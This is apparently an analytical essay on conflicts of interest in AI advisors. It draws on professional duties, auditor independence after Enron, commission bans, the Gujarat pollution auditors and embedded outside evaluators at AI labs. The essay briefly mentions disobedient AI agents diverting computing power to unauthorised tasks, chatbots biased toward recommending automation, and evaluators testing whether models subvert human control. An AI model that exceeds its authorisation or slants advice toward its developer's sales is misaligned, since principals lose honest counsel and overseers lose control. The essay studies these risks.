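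The experiment makes the players bear the risk. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect to win 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect (1 − *p*) × 68 each, where *p* is the risk that the race wipes out a player's winnings. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once *p* exceeds about 13%. Similarly, a company's advisor has a reason to seek mutual restraint if an accident would ruin the company, but not if an equally bad accident would ruin only strangers.

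*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) identifies a related problem with disobedient AI agents, which divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. When this also harms other firms, investors may not take all of the harm into account. Perfectly obedient agents would not solve this problem when their principal wanted the harmful task done.

Gradual disempowerment can work in the same way, with many more players. Suppose 100 firms would each gain 2 by automating a department. Nobody knows how to value the influence people lose when a department is automated, but assume that each automation sets back the people behind each of the 100 firms by 0.03. A firm that automates is then 1.97 better off, so a loyal advisor recommends it. Once all 100 have automated, each has gained 2 and lost 3.

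Retaliation is a poor safeguard in this case. A hundred firms would struggle to monitor one another, and they would punish automation by automating more, which is the harm they were trying to prevent. Many of the people who lose influence, such as the insurer's clerks, also have no way to retaliate.

### How professions limit loyalty

Human professions have long had to decide when an advisor's loyalty should give way to other people's safety. American lawyers must normally keep a client's secrets. One reason, the American Bar Association says in its model rules, is that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so obey the law, if it is private. But *Rule 1.6* lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. She may also reveal secrets to prevent a crime or fraud that would do serious financial damage, if the client is using her services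 to commit it.

An earlier version of the rule covered only imminent deaths and injuries. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations* explains the change with a hypothetical company whose discarded plutonium might take years to poison anyone. The comments on Minnesota's version, *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct, describe a client who accidentally releases toxic waste into a town's water. The lawyer may disclose this without knowing who will drink the water or showing that the client committed a crime.

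Diffuse, lawful harm can therefore qualify for disclosure if it is physical and likely enough, but lost jobs and lost influence would not. A reckless AI race might qualify, but a lawyer would struggle to show that deaths were reasonably certain. Minnesota permits her to disclose but does not require it, and expects her to try persuading the client first where she can. North Dakota's *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires disclosure to prevent death or serious injury.

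In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court said that a patient's right to confidentiality gives way when others are in danger. The case arose from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. According to Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he would kill a woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

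The duty is narrower than that sentence suggests. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a boy within a day. The court decided that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the threat identified no particular victim. Under this approach, an advisor that foresaw harm to workers or citizens in general would owe them nothing, even if the harm was violent. California has since clarified that therapists must protect a potential victim but don't always have to give a warning to do so, according to *No duty to warn in California*.

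Auditors owe a much broader duty. In *United States v. Arthur Young*, the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's papers on the oil company Amerada Hess, which had told the firm not to hand them over. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the tax authorities. It contrasted the lawyer, who loyally represents the client, with the independent auditor, a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. An auditor who doubts a company's accounts, or cannot examine them properly, must refuse to give them a clean opinion, which alerts investors. The auditor's duty therefore covers harm spread across thousands of investors, but only if it comes from misleading accounts. An auditor has no grounds to object when a company accurately reports its profits from a lawful but dangerous race.

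Engineers come closest to having a general duty to outsiders. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to hold the public's safety, health and welfare "paramount" while also serving clients faithfully. If a client overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client and any other appropriate authority. This duty applies even if nobody has broken the law, and it protects anyone who might be harmed, such as people crossing an unsafe bridge. "Welfare" might even include people's influence over their society, but the duty to notify covers only danger to life and property. The code merely encourages engineers to protect the environment for future generations, and gradual disempowerment is more like long-term environmental harm than a bridge collapse.

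The law can also penalise people who help a wrongdoer. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses *gatekeeper liability* to mean liability imposed on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant may stop a fraud by refusing to certify false accounts. Because this liability depends on misconduct, it can cover harm to a large, anonymous group, but not lawful harm unless legislators first prohibit it. An AI advisor would also be a weak gatekeeper if the principal could ignore its refusal and ask another model.

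### Objections to duties to outsiders

Legislators could give AI advisors an engineer's duty and extend it to lawful harm. One objection is that principals would then stop confiding in them. The Tarasoff court considered the damage to therapy too uncertain to outweigh a threatened life, but later evidence suggests that the damage can be serious. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used differences in when and how American states adopted duty-to-warn laws to estimate that mandatory ones raised the homicide rate by 5%. Some patients may have avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. The effect is surprisingly large, since most killers presumably never confide in a therapist, and other changes in those states may explain part of it. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that a duty to protect outsiders will make them safer.

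A ministry that expected its chatbot to report dangerous plans would probably not tell the chatbot about such plans, and so would get advice based on incomplete information. False alarms would add to the distrust. The Thompson court quoted a calculation in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test classifies 95% of people correctly. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 future killers but also 4,995 harmless people, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. A chatbot watching for rare, dangerous plans in millions of conversations would face similar odds.

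Telling the principal about the harm would damage trust much less than telling the authorities. Minnesota's *Rule 2.1 Advisor* (2005) lets lawyers raise moral, economic, social and political considerations with a client. A chatbot could also tell the insurer's managers how automation would harm the clerks, or tell a ministry that racing would endanger neighbouring countries, and leave the decision to them. They might ignore the warning, but a principal that had overlooked the harm might reconsider, and one that disagreed would still have honest advice about its own interests.

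A second objection is that developers would use the duty to impose their politics. Reasonable people disagree about whether automating insurance claims harms the public, because it may eliminate clerks' jobs but lower premiums. A developer that settled the question in training would be deciding it for all its customers. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that making private firms enforce public rules can create "unaccountable authority" if lawmakers design the system badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an AI agent falls short of the duty of loyalty if it puts its developer's idea of harmlessness above the principal's values and so deprives the principal of a benefit. It concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal except where the agents' actions would break the law.

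That limit keeps developers out of politics, but it does nothing about lawful harm. A broader duty would also make bias harder to detect. If the chatbot could recommend automation because it served the public, the managers could not easily tell whether that was the real reason or an excuse to sell agents. The advisor should at least have to separate its advice about the principal's interests from its view of everyone else's.

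Finally, principals could switch to a less scrupulous advisor. In the racing example, suppose only the first company's advisor takes the public into account and persuades its client to hold back. The second company races, earns 4 and still imposes its cost on the public, while the first earns nothing and has a strong reason to change advisors. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a related danger, in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain with one another. This could start a race to the bottom that destroys much of the value the agents are bargaining over.

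Licensing limits such switching among lawyers because every licensed lawyer in a state must follow the same rules. AI advisors have no equivalent, and a company can download an open-weight model and retrain it to ignore outsiders. A duty to outsiders would therefore have to cover most of the capable models on both sides of a rivalry to restrain a principal determined to race. It could still help with principals who have no strong wish to race and would follow the first advice they got.

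### Changing the principals' incentives

Principals can also change the game themselves by agreeing to an enforceable limit. A loyal advisor that understood the racing example would tell its client to seek one, because it would raise the client's payoff from 1 to 3. Suppose both companies agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and fine it *F*. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, if *qF* is greater than 1. If the inspectors catch half of all violations, any fine above 2 is enough.

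But rivals can agree at the public's expense too. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) explains that AI pricing agents that compete repeatedly can keep prices high, and fear of retaliation can support those prices just as it supports restraint in a race. Competition authorities might also object if insurers agreed to delay automation, even to protect their staff. In a Deadlock game, the rivals have no reason to agree on restraint.

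Public regulation can help there by making principals pay for the harm. With the Deadlock payoffs above, a charge of 2 on each racer would reduce the value of racing to 0.4 against a rival that holds back and to zero against one that races. Holding back would earn 1 and 0.6 in the same two cases. Loyal advisors would then recommend holding back without having to judge the public interest. For lawful harm spread over many people, this seems better than asking each advisor to judge the harm, because an elected legislature can decide what counts as harm and the rule applies whichever advisor the principal chooses.

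A regulator would still have to estimate the harm. That is feasible for some accidents but very hard for a loss of influence that builds up over thousands of handovers, so the regulator might have to restrict some kinds of delegation instead of charging for them. Governments racing against each other have no regulator above them and would have to rely on agreements they can verify. Countries outside the race would need a say in those agreements, because the rivals might otherwise settle on a pace that suits them but endangers everyone else.

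## Separating advice from product sales

A duty of loyalty forbids an advisor to act on her conflict of interest but doesn't remove the conflict. *Structural separation* goes further and bans a firm, or a unit within it, from both giving advice and selling the product it advises on. The developer of the insurer's chatbot would have to choose between advising on automation and selling agents. The best-known ban of this kind applies to accountants, and Congress passed it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

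### Enron's auditor

Investors rely on an auditor to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it consulting and other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other services. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. The Powers report (2002), which Enron's board commissioned, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals.

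Andersen therefore risked losing its consulting work as well as the audit if it angered Enron, and it also had to judge arrangements it had advised on. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep Enron. That November Enron admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

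A simple model shows how much a ban on consulting could have changed. Suppose an auditor that refuses to approve doubtful accounts has a probability *q* of losing a client that pays *F* a year, while approving them brings an expected penalty of *L* in lawsuits and lost reputation. An auditor that considers only next year's money approves the accounts when

*qF* > *L*.

If *q* is one half, Andersen would have approved Enron's accounts whenever the penalty *L* was below $26 million. Without the other services, it would have approved them only if *L* was below $12.5 million. The ban would therefore have changed its decision only for penalties between those two figures. Below $12.5 million, the audit fee alone would have been enough to corrupt it.

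Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management and recruitment, investment services, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The firm can still sell the company tax advice and other permitted services if the board's audit committee approves them in advance. It can also sell consulting to any company it doesn't audit.

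### Whether consulting fees lowered audit quality

Enron's case cannot show whether consulting fees made Andersen lax, since it might have been just as lax for the audit fee alone. From 2001, American companies had to publish what they paid their auditors, which let researchers compare many companies. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies which spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of massaging their profits. For example, they more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that much of this evidence depended on how researchers measured the fees and adjusted for companies' performance.

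An auditor issues a *going-concern opinion* to warn investors that a company may not survive the coming year, and few clients welcome one. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between non-audit service fees and the chance of a warning. They suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing the fees.

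*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Corrections were not significantly more common among companies that paid their auditors to design information systems or do internal audits, two of the services that section 201 banned. They were less common among companies that bought tax services from their auditors, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business from the tax work, and more common among companies that bought unspecified other services. These results are not conclusive, because companies chose how much consulting to buy and some false accounts are never discovered.

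Experiments suggest that being hired can bias an auditor even without consulting fees. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. They were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside party. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people assigned to one side of a sale valued the business in that side's favour even in private estimates, where they were paid for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their own biased figures. Section 201 does not address this problem, because the company still pays for its audit.

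Three of the four largest accounting firms also returned to consulting. They had sold or spun off their consulting businesses around the time of the scandal, then built new ones to serve companies they did not audit. One of the three firms, EY, planned to split its audit and consulting businesses completely but gave up in April 2023. Its partners disagreed partly over the tax specialists, because the auditors needed them too. Britain's accounting regulator chose a milder remedy and asked the four firms to run their audit practices separately, each with its own board and finances, by mid-2024.

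### Banning commissions

Another way to remove the incentive is to change who pays the adviser. At the end of 2012 the UK banned investment advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended, so clients now pay them directly. The same reform required advisers to hold higher qualifications, which makes it harder to credit any improvement to the ban alone.

Two years later the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), written by consultants it had hired. The review found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The mix changed abruptly around the date of the ban, so gradual trends such as the growth of online investment platforms could not fully explain the change. Product charges fell by at least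 the amount of the old commissions. But advisers' own charges probably rose for some clients, and the consultants could not tell whether clients were paying more or less overall.

Critics say the ban priced ordinary savers out of advice. The consultants found little sign of this in 2014, since most advisers were willing to take on more clients. But some clients saw the true cost for the first time and decided the advice wasn't worth it. Ring (2016), in *The retail distribution review*, agreed that the reform had reduced commission bias but argued that it was failing many consumers. *Please advise me* (2025), by a working party of British actuaries, describes an "advice gap" of millions of people who cannot get affordable advice. It quotes the FCA's 2023 statement that advice is often out of reach for all but the already wealthy.

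The actuaries cite research in which people who took professional advice between 2001 and 2006 had gained nearly £48,000 more after ten years than people who took none. But people who seek advice may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their savings. The advice also predates the ban, so if it did cause the gain, the gain is evidence that commission-paid advice was better than none, as it may have been for some savers in Oregon. The working party writes from the point of view of life insurers, many of which used to pay the commissions. It proposes letting clients pay for advice through charges on the product, so that they don't risk a bill for advice that leads to no purchase, but advisers paid only in this way would earn nothing when they advised a client not to buy.

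In 2020 the FCA banned a very similar arrangement, called *contingent charging*, for advice on giving up a *defined benefit* pension, which promises an income for life. Many advisers had charged only if the client transferred out. According to *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, which introduces the FCA's 2025 evaluation, this incentive and advisers' own behavioural biases led to recommendations that often didn't serve clients. The evaluation covers market structure, prices and how many people took advice. It does not fully assess whether the advice became more suitable, the question that matters most to clients, because suitability is difficult and costly to measure.

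The EU has been more cautious. It banned advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions, and its executive, the European Commission, then considered a general ban. In May 2023 the Commission instead proposed banning commissions only on sales made without advice. Negotiators dropped that narrower ban too in their December 2025 compromise, which relies on stricter tests of whether a commission benefits the client.

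A developer that charges the insurer for each claim its agents settle is levying something close to a contingent charge, because it earns the money only if the managers automate. A flat fee covering both the chatbot and the agents would remove this incentive to recommend automation. But it could create the opposite incentive, because running agents costs the developer money and it would earn more if the managers kept their clerks. The managers could avoid both problems by paying for the advice separately and buying any agents from someone else.

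### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system produced mostly false reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

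The researchers persuaded the regulator to try a different system for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting them find their own clients. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

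Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the rechecks. Pollution also has a true value that a second team can measure, so false reports are much easier to catch than biased advice would be.

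### Barring an advisor from supplying the system

Governments have a similar problem when they hire companies to tell them what to buy. In the 1950s the US Air Force hired the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to direct the development of ballistic missiles and barred it from making the missiles' hardware. The firm later merged with a manufacturer, and competitors complained that it had an unfair advantage. In 1960 the Air Force helped set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of the advisory work.

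American procurement rules call this an *organisational conflict of interest*. A company that gives the government technical direction on a system, without overall responsibility for building it, generally cannot supply the system or its major components, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to the supplier. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, gives the example of a company that directs the technical work on a submarine's power plant. The company may not sell the Navy the turbines or propellers, but it may sell the navigation equipment.

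The rules also cover companies that write specifications, because they could tailor them to their own products, and companies that evaluate bids, because they might be evaluating their own. An agency can waive the bar if applying it would not serve the government's interest. The bar is easy to enforce because an official only needs to check who gave the advice and who is bidding, and doesn't have to prove that the advice was biased.

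### When the advice and the product are the same model

An AI developer cannot easily separate its advice from its product, because the same model may answer managers' questions and run the agents that settle claims. If a law forced the developer to move the chatbot into a new company, that company would probably license a model from its former parent or a competitor, and the model would keep any bias from its training. The licence fee might also give the supplier a new reason to care what the chatbot recommends.

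Advice can be just as hard to separate from sales when people give it. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm to bring Claude into mid-sized companies. Anthropic's engineers will help "identify where Claude can have the most impact" and build the systems. Software companies commonly do this, and a client presumably knows that the engineers want to sell Claude, but a manager who asks a general chatbot whether to automate may not see its answer as part of a sale.

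Partial forms of separation are more practical, and each leaves something behind.

| Arrangement | Incentive it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only firm | Revenue from the recommended system | The lean of any model the firm uses, and its own interest in longer projects |
| Procurement bar | The chance to supply this particular system | Gains from wider use of AI elsewhere |
| Advertising-free assistant | Payments from advertisers | The developer's sales of its own products |

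The insurer could hire a firm that sells only advice and takes no money from developers. The firm could test the agents alongside the clerks and report the results. But if its consultants draft the report with a chatbot that favours automation, they may pass that bias on to the insurer in a report that appears independent. The firm should tell the insurer which models it used. A firm that charges by the day would also have reason to recommend a complicated project over leaving the department as it is.

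A procurement bar suits large buyers. A ministry deciding whether to automate benefit claims could bar any developer whose model advised it from the resulting contract, including as a supplier to the winning bidder, since the winner might build its system on that model. The bar could easily exclude too many companies, though. If officials had casually asked four leading chatbots about the project, the ministry might have to turn away all four developers. It would be better to choose one model for the formal advice, record the conversations and bar only that model's developer.

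Even a developer barred from supplying what it recommends might favour automation, because it expects to win contracts on which other developers have advised. In a decision about an AI race, the bar could stop a developer from advising a government to speed up its programme and then supplying the computing. But few companies understand the most advanced systems, so the government might lose either a valuable advisor or its best supplier, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to grant a waiver.

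A simpler kind of separation is to keep advertising out of assistants. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised they would not influence its answers, while Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of them. Excluding advertisers removes a serious temptation, because a chatbot sold sponsored books effectively in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But it doesn't address the insurer's main worry, since a developer without advertising income depends more on subscriptions and usage fees, and agents that settle claims all day generate a lot of usage.

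### Who chooses, pays and edits outside evaluators

If separation cannot remove bias from AI advice, outside evaluators have to look for it, and they can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself will pay for the evaluation, although it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which is available yet.

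Accenture could lose more than its fee if it reported that Claude models were unsafe, because the report could damage its own sales. It is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said Accenture also has a dedicated business group to bring Claude to its clients, with plans involving about 30,000 staff. Accenture began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm and split from the firm in 2000, shortly before Enron's collapse.

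In October 2026 Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a test of independence under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems more likely to pass than Accenture, since METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

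A month before these terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similarly close ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The October terms address part of the criticism by ruling out a veto, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and could presumably end the arrangement.

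OpenAI's arrangements give the company more control. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit, has published the most detail about its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant requests for further access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those could include OpenAI's most capable models, which the public has no other way to examine.

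Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which the company turned down.

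Some of the terms limit how far OpenAI can use redactions to hide bad news. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce has a similar right, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The right to explain limits works a little like an accountant's refusal to give a clean opinion, because readers learn that something was missing even if they cannot learn what.

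Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will do its own hiring, so it could choose the auditor it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

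These evaluators are also looking for problems other than a bias toward automation. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A model could do well on both and still recommend automation too often. Someone would have to ask the evaluators to check models' advice as well, and a developer that profits from the bias has little reason to do so.

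The Gujarat trial suggests how a regulator or a group of large customers could organise such audits. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and the organisers would assign auditors by lot from an approved list. A second team would rerun a random 20% of the test cases. If an auditor had falsified the results of ten cases, the chance that the second team would miss all of them would be about

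0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Rerunning a prompt is cheap compared with measuring a chimney's emissions, so the second team could check far more than a fifth.

A lottery protects against favouritism only if the list contains enough competent auditors, and few companies and nonprofits can evaluate advanced models. Many of their staff may also share the developers' expectations about AI. An auditor who believes that automation is inevitable could mistake a biased recommendation for good sense, whoever pays her. The organisers could reduce that risk by recruiting people who know the work, such as experienced claims managers, to help write the cases and judge the answers.

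## Requiring neutral or balanced advice

A neutrality rule governs the advice itself, whatever caused the chatbot's bias. A regulator could impose one by law, or a large customer could require one by contract. But people mean at least four things by "neutral advice", and a chatbot's advice could be neutral in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings of neutrality

A *refusal* rule lets the chatbot supply facts but not recommend anything. An *equal-space* rule requires it to give each option about the same amount of space. *Mirrored treatment* means responding alike to opposite requests, such as one for help replacing the clerks and one for help keeping them. A *strongest-case* rule requires the chatbot to make the best argument for each option, in terms that option's supporters would accept, and then say which it would choose.

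| Rule | "Should we automate this decision?" | "Should we match our rival's pace?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gives costs and error rates, then stops | Describes the rival's programme, then stops |
| Equal space | One paragraph for the AI and one for the clerks, whatever the trials found | One paragraph for matching and one for holding back |
| Mirrored treatment | Gives equally good help to a manager who wants the AI and one who wants the clerks | Gives the rival the same advice on the same facts |
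| Strongest case | Argues for the AI, the clerks and a trial of both, then recommends one | Argues for matching, holding back and a mutual limit, then recommends one |

A chatbot that urged both rivals to speed up would pass the mirrored test because it treats them alike. To catch this, an auditor would have to reverse the choice as well as the sides, by also asking the chatbot whether to match a rival that has slowed down. If the chatbot recommended matching only when the rival sped up, it would be biased toward racing.

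### The fairness doctrine

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required them to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. This *fairness doctrine* did not require equal time, and stations could choose the speakers and formats.

Critics said the Fairness Doctrine made stations avoid controversy, since a station that aired no argument about nuclear power was unlikely to face a complaint about airing only one side. The FCC accepted this criticism in 1985 and dropped the doctrine in 1987. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The rise fits the critics' account, but music was also moving to FM, and satellites had made national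 talk shows cheap to distribute. Many of the new shows were openly partisan, so the increase in discussion did not necessarily give listeners more balance.

The doctrine may have worked better against cigarettes. In 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, requiring stations that ran the advertisements to give free time to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% over the next three years. It rose slightly after January 1971, when Congress's ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect and stations no longer had to run the replies. Taxes and health warnings also affected smoking, but the sequence suggests that a compulsory reply can change behaviour when it supplies facts that the seller leaves out.

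A developer that could be fined for unbalanced advice on automation might make its chatbot refuse all questions on the subject. A narrower rule could avoid this by requiring a chatbot that recommends an AI system to report known failures of similar systems.

### False balance

Journalists have often followed something like an equal-space rule by custom. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. PBS's *Avoiding False Equivalence* now advises its stations that fairness does not require equal coverage for people who deny climate change.

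Reporting the state of expert opinion alongside the arguments on each side may not stop those arguments from making experts seem more divided. In an experiment by Koehler (2016), people saw how many economists took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers.

The insurer could lose a lot of information this way. Suppose ten independent trials have compared an AI system with claims clerks, and each trial had a 70% chance of correctly identifying which was more accurate. Nine favoured the clerks and one favoured the AI. Managers who began with no view should put the odds that the clerks are more accurate at

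(0.7 / 0.3)⁹⁻¹ ≈ 880 to 1.

A chatbot that gave equal space to one trial on each side would leave them at even odds. Real trials share flaws, so odds of 880 to 1 are too high, but even odds would be a far worse estimate.

An essay published by LSE (2018) proposes a form of news coverage similar to the strongest-case rule. A report would begin with the uncontroversial facts and then present competing perspectives, with the journalist testing each side's claims against the evidence. A chatbot following this model would report all ten trials before arguing for either option.

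### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

Governments have tried to get balanced advice by having several people argue. The political scientist Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that officials with different views debate in front of the president. He thought this would work only if the advocates had comparable influence, information and analytical help, the president took part, and there was time for real debate. A "custodian" would run the process, bring in missing viewpoints and avoid pushing a policy of his own.

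The evidence that balanced advice improves decisions comes mostly from history. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) rated how American presidents handled 19 international crises and found that decisions made with fewer procedural faults, such as ignoring alternatives, tended to turn out better. But historians who know that a decision failed may look harder for faults in how officials made it.

Appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the favoured plan, is a simpler method. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. Sincere dissent seems to work better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who really held a minority view prompted more and better ideas than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In a related experiment by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate led people to think of further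 reasons for the view they already held. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups of employees and managers from seeking only evidence that supported their choice.

An official dissenter can also make a group feel more thorough than it is. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described how George Ball's colleagues treated his sincere objections to the Vietnam War as those of an in-house devil's advocate, which let them feel that they had heard the other side.

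A chatbot that argues for every option does not meet George's condition that advocates have their own information and analytical help, because it plays all the roles itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers dismiss its counterarguments as they would those of a devil's advocate. The insurer could instead ask a claims manager who really wants to keep the clerks to make that case, and give her time and a research budget of her own. Consulting another developer's model might also help, if that model did not lean the same way.

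### Neutrality rules in federal contracts

The US government has more freedom to demand neutrality as a customer than as a regulator. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Chatbots do not need scarce frequencies, so a neutrality law covering all of them would probably meet the same objection as the newspaper law.

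President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) therefore deals with procurement, requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to be truthful and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgments, for instance by revealing its instructions to the model, so in practice the principle is partly a disclosure rule.

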